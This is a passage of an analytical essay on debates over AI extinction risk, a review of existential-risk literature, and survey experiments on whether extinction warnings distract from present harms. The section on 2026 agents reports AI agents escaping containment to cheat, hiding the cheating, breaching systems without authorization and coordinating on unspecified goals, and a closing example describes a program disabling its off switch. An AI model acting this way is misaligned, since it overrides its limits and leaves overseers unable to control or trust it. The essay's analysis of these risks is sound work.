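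Krüger's concern is closer to what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both this and the active kind, in which a system undermines attempts to control it, and adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Krüger's place on the panel shows that DFKI's leadership took part in the international work on these risks, but not how likely he thought extinction was.

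### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in that summer's incidents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he adds that the agents altered their answers to hide the cheating.

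Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online.

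These cases make it hard to maintain that software without a will cannot act against its makers' instructions, but they do not establish why it did so. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the Hugging Face breach. The default reading is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide that they did. Better security would address the first problem, but it might not stop an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them.

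Neither reading establishes extinction risk. At Hugging Face, people discovered the breach and stopped it. To threaten everyone, an agent would have to withstand people trying to shut it down and then do far more harm than a break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Published incidents are a biased sample because they include only agents that somebody caught.

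Bengio's prominence is another reason to treat this evidence with care. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and founded LawZero, which receives public money to develop a remedy. The panel has 40 members and the report has many more contributors, so neither reflects only his opinions, but the two are not fully independent sources.

### What 81 papers take for granted

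Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue?* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the academic literature on existential risk. Heil is the researcher who interviewed von Wendt. In September 2024 the three researchers searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of them then read each paper, and they excluded another 29, leaving 81.

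Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and infer general ability from success in games and benchmarks. A considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many attach probabilities or dates to events that nobody knows how to forecast. One paper concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize.

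A risk researcher could concede much of this. Papers that assume a conscious machine are open to Karger's objection, and a precise percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. But the argument from goals doesn't depend on consciousness or a predicted date. Even a sound objection to one paper's catastrophe scenario doesn't rule out other scenarios.

The search also limits what the review can show. Its terms favor papers about catastrophe, so it would miss a technical study of why agents pursue the wrong goal if the study never mentioned extinction. The authors acknowledge that the two databases do not cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view. The search also predates the incidents of 2026 by almost two years. The authors hold that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, so their case for giving them low priority has to rest on judgments of plausibility,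 much as the opposing case does.

Their complaint about missing material conditions is harder to answer. A system that outlasted humanity would need electricity, spare parts and replacement chips, all of which people supply today. A researcher who predicts extinction has to explain how machines would take over that work, or why a system would destroy the people it depended on. When Bengio says that AI might one day manage without human beings, he assumes that someone will have solved this problem. Von Wendt's definition of an uncontrollable AI doesn't require a solution, because a system could resist every correction while people still ran the power stations.

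## Whether extinction warnings distract from present problems

People who doubt that AI could escape human control often also argue that extinction warnings are harmful because they draw attention away from biased decisions, false information and other damage AI already causes. This distraction argument combines three claims: that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, that governments and funders divert time and money from real dangers to a speculative one, and that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them. Survey experiments can test the first claim, but testing the second requires evidence from laws, budgets and political agendas. Even if the third were proven, and a company issued a warning for selfish reasons, the warning could still be true or false.

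### German researchers and the pause letter

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich, gave a detailed German version of the argument within days of the pause letter. In an interview the university published on 3 April 2023, he complained that the letter invoked AGI when people should have been discussing products then entering the market. He also objected that it addressed GPT-4's successors when ChatGPT was already spreading misinformation and bias. He thought its demands also distracted from existing ways to govern AI, such as the OECD's AI principles, which came with more than 400 implementation tools.

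These complaints are about what experts and politicians discuss. Gasser did not show that anyone had stopped working on bias because of the letter, and it was too early to tell. He also accepted much of the letter's premise, saying that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful AI to always be reliable, honest and harmless.

DFKI's Georg Rehm made the argument indirectly. In the message calling the letter hype, Rehm recommended an essay by the American linguist Emily Bender, who asks policymakers in its title not to fall for the "distractions" of AI hype. In July, Hagendorff (2023) wrote in *KI-Alarmismus zwischen Spekulation und Selbstüberhöhung* that discussions of existential risk had come to the foreground "without this being justified on objective grounds". This is an objection to how much attention the risk received, and someone could agree with it and still doubt that the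 attention came at the expense of anything else.

Two German professors who signed the pause letter were still concerned with present problems. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Holger Hoos said the six-month pause was meant to give people time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He disliked the dominance of Microsoft and Google and wanted the EU to build a public AI center for about €10 billion. Ute Schmid, who holds the chair of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, signed although she thought a halt was unachievable. As Jungkunz reported in April 2023, she feared that language models would flood the internet with propaganda, and she wanted researchers, companies and politicians to decide what to regulate in work, education, journalism and medicine. She also called for research that combines machine learning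 with knowledge-based methods, which is roughly what Karger recommends.

Two of the letter's thousands of signatories show that its supporters and critics often wanted the same things, but they are too few to show how the letter affected the wider debate.

Karger comes near the distraction argument in his January 2026 essay but doesn't make it. He complains that exaggerated success stories obscure the "fundamental limitations" of current AI and lead users and investors to expect too much. He doesn't say that warnings of doom have this effect.

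### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

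The researchers had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

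The extinction headlines made people take extinction somewhat more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
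| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

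A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly different from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. It deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, and its published figures imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That makes a large distraction effect unlikely among Americans, but Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't show whether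 the fall in Study 2 came from them.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms, which is hard to understand if they were seriously imagining the end of humanity. The rating scale may not capture much of what people think about catastrophes.

Participants in the experiments also saw only a handful of headlines in a survey, whereas the public has had years of coverage. In a newspaper, a headline about extinction takes up space that a story about biased hiring software might have filled. Comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing does not measure this displacement. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present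 ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because the study tested only what happens in readers' minds.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organizations that want to mobilize people, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about present harms.

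### Laws, money and political attention

There is less evidence on politics, and it is more mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible.

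Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that a focus on immediate harms can also be too narrow, because it may overlook people in poorer countries. Misinformation campaigns were already doing damage in Kenya before language models arrived.

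The evidence from 2023 is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, which suggests that present problems lost some attention. But the American executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Funding for work on present problems continued too. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

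More recent events in Europe seem at first to give the distraction argument more support. In *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, a commentary for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) points out that the EU withdrew a planned AI liability directive in 2025 and agreed in May 2026 to loosen its rules for high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern present uses of AI. In a speech in September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, nevertheless warned of the dangers of self-learning models and praised the AI Act without mentioning that the EU had just weakened it.

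Europe got more warnings and weaker protection at about the same time, but that doesn't mean one caused the other. Rudl himself says that politicians are afraid of falling behind, and that fear would explain looser rules even if extinction warnings had no effect. Showing distraction would require evidence that officials dropped or delayed work on present harms because they were busy with future ones.

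### What the companies gain

Schmollack (2026) wrote in *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, published in the Berlin daily taz in September, that warnings from technology bosses were probably more a marketing strategy than a sign of real danger. When a company says its product could end humanity, investors may mainly hear that the product is powerful.

Rudl suspects that the warnings benefit AI companies in another way too. He thinks the industry would like the public to carry the risk while the companies keep the profits, and he cites Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who suggested nationalizing AI companies because otherwise all his customers would sue. Rudl thinks people should take the bosses' warnings seriously without taking them at their word. This seems a better response than Schmollack's, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

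The marketing explanation also fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter, because company heads gave up nothing by signing the statement. Professors such as Hoos and Schmid, who signed the letter, were not selling chatbots, although academics can also benefit from public interest in their field. None of these commentators has measured whether warnings bring in investment or favorable laws.

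### The dangers Germans stressed in 2026

In late February 2026, the news magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover story called "deadly intelligence", illustrated with a robot head that was half human and half metal skull. HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), a blog post from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticizes the article for treating chatbots, drones, combat jets and robots as a single superintelligence. It argues that this hides less dramatic systems that already help decide who gets a loan, which posts stay online and when people work.

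The post's best example is about weapons. The Spiegel article describes AI-guided drones at length but never uses the term "autonomous weapon systems", the name under which governments have been negotiating at the United Nations since 2014. A reader alarmed by the article would not learn what the talks are called or how to follow them. This version of the distraction argument is easy to check by reading the article. But a frightening cover might also make more readers care about rules for drones, and the post offers no evidence of how readers reacted.

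The post also states that machines "do not simply act" and that people deploy them. This claim was easier to defend in March than after the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People had deployed those agents and remain responsible for them, but nobody had told the agents to break in.

A professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, was certain that AI would not take over the world, according to the headline of Walsroder Zeitung's *Potsdamer HPI-Professor ist sich sicher*. The institute's new managing director, Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, proposed in Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (24 September 2026) that inspectors examine the AI of American technology companies. The pause letter's signatories had asked for outside audits, and so had Gasser, who considered the letter a distraction. People who disagree about extinction can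 thus agree on inspections, though they may want inspectors to look for different things. For example, a test for bias in lending would not reveal whether an agent can evade shutdown.

Karger's colleagues at DFKI also differ in their views of the danger. Andreas Dengel, who heads its Kaiserslautern site, wrote *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* in response to Sam Altman's remark that "we are now in the singularity". Dengel calls the singularity a long-term possibility and notes that such statements attract investment, especially before a stock market listing. He sees the danger in badly chosen goals. An agent built for efficiency might make excellent local decisions and still push society in a harmful direction. Karger gives a similar warning about optimizing for a single criterion.

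Dengel also says that AI is still far from building ever more powerful AI by itself, and that humans remain the source of innovation. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This still fits Dengel's view that people use AI to build the next AI, but the distance may be shrinking, which makes his claim that AI is "far" from doing so by itself less certain.

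Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, is more worried about speed. In Müller's *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he told the German Informatics Society that agents that can plan and write code clearly make harmful activity easier, and that researchers need more time to build safeguards before highly autonomous systems spread. He sees regulation as a way to gain that time and cites Stuart Russell. Sonntag did not endorse a pause or mention extinction, but his reasoning is much closer to the pause letter's than Rehm's was in 2023. For medicine, he favors "weak AI" with narrow responsibilities and results that experts can check.

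### Karger's reliability project

Karger worries most that voters will rely on chatbots whose answers may be wrong. He recalls Britons who felt badly informed after the 2016 Brexit vote. Chatbot makers tell users in small print to check important information, but Karger observes that people use chatbots to avoid that work. He therefore prefers improving the chatbots to changing users' habits.

Under Karger's plan, a public-private partnership would spend nine months preparing from April 2026, start work in January 2027 and, he hopes, reach its goal by December 2028. The money would go mainly to people. The €600 million figure, about seven times DFKI's estimated financial volume for 2022, comes from his estimate for an awareness campaign. It does not measure the cost of the research, which Karger admits nobody can quantify precisely.

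No ministry, party or company appears to have taken up the proposal publicly. Unless preparations began out of sight, the schedule has already slipped.

Karger's aim has support from Ralf Möller, who speaks for the German Informatics Society's AI chapter and also stresses the need for formal guarantees in *AI is more than just ChatGPT* (Müller, 2026). But it is hard to make election advice as reliable as a calculator. Software could check whether a party's platform contains a given promise or whether two of its promises contradict each other, and Karger mentions consistency as something voters should be able to check. Software could not settle whether a pension reform will work, which is a forecast, or whether it is fair, which is partly a matter of values. Karger distinguishes facts from opinions in the same essay, so a chatbot that is reliable on his terms would have to tell voters which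 of their questions it cannot settle.

Such research would in some ways help people who fear a loss of control. An AI that reports its own uncertainty honestly is easier to supervise, and Bengio's Scientist AI rests on a similar hope. Errors also matter more once a chatbot can act. Krishna Gummadi, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, explains in *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig* (Hergersberg, 2026) that chatbots now call on hundreds of outside tools. The interview includes the question of what happens when one returns nonsense. One speaker at a German press briefing, Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), said that systems able to act in several steps could be more productive but also more likely to behave in unforeseen ways.

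But accurate answers do not make an agent's goals safe. The insurer's claims program disabled its off switch because it estimated the consequences well, and better estimates would only have improved its plan. Reliability could even remove a safeguard, since agents that make fewer mistakes are better at carrying out long plans, including harmful ones. To address loss of control, Karger's project would also have to test what a system does when its instructions conflict with its goal, and whether it tells the truth when doing so would get it switched off.
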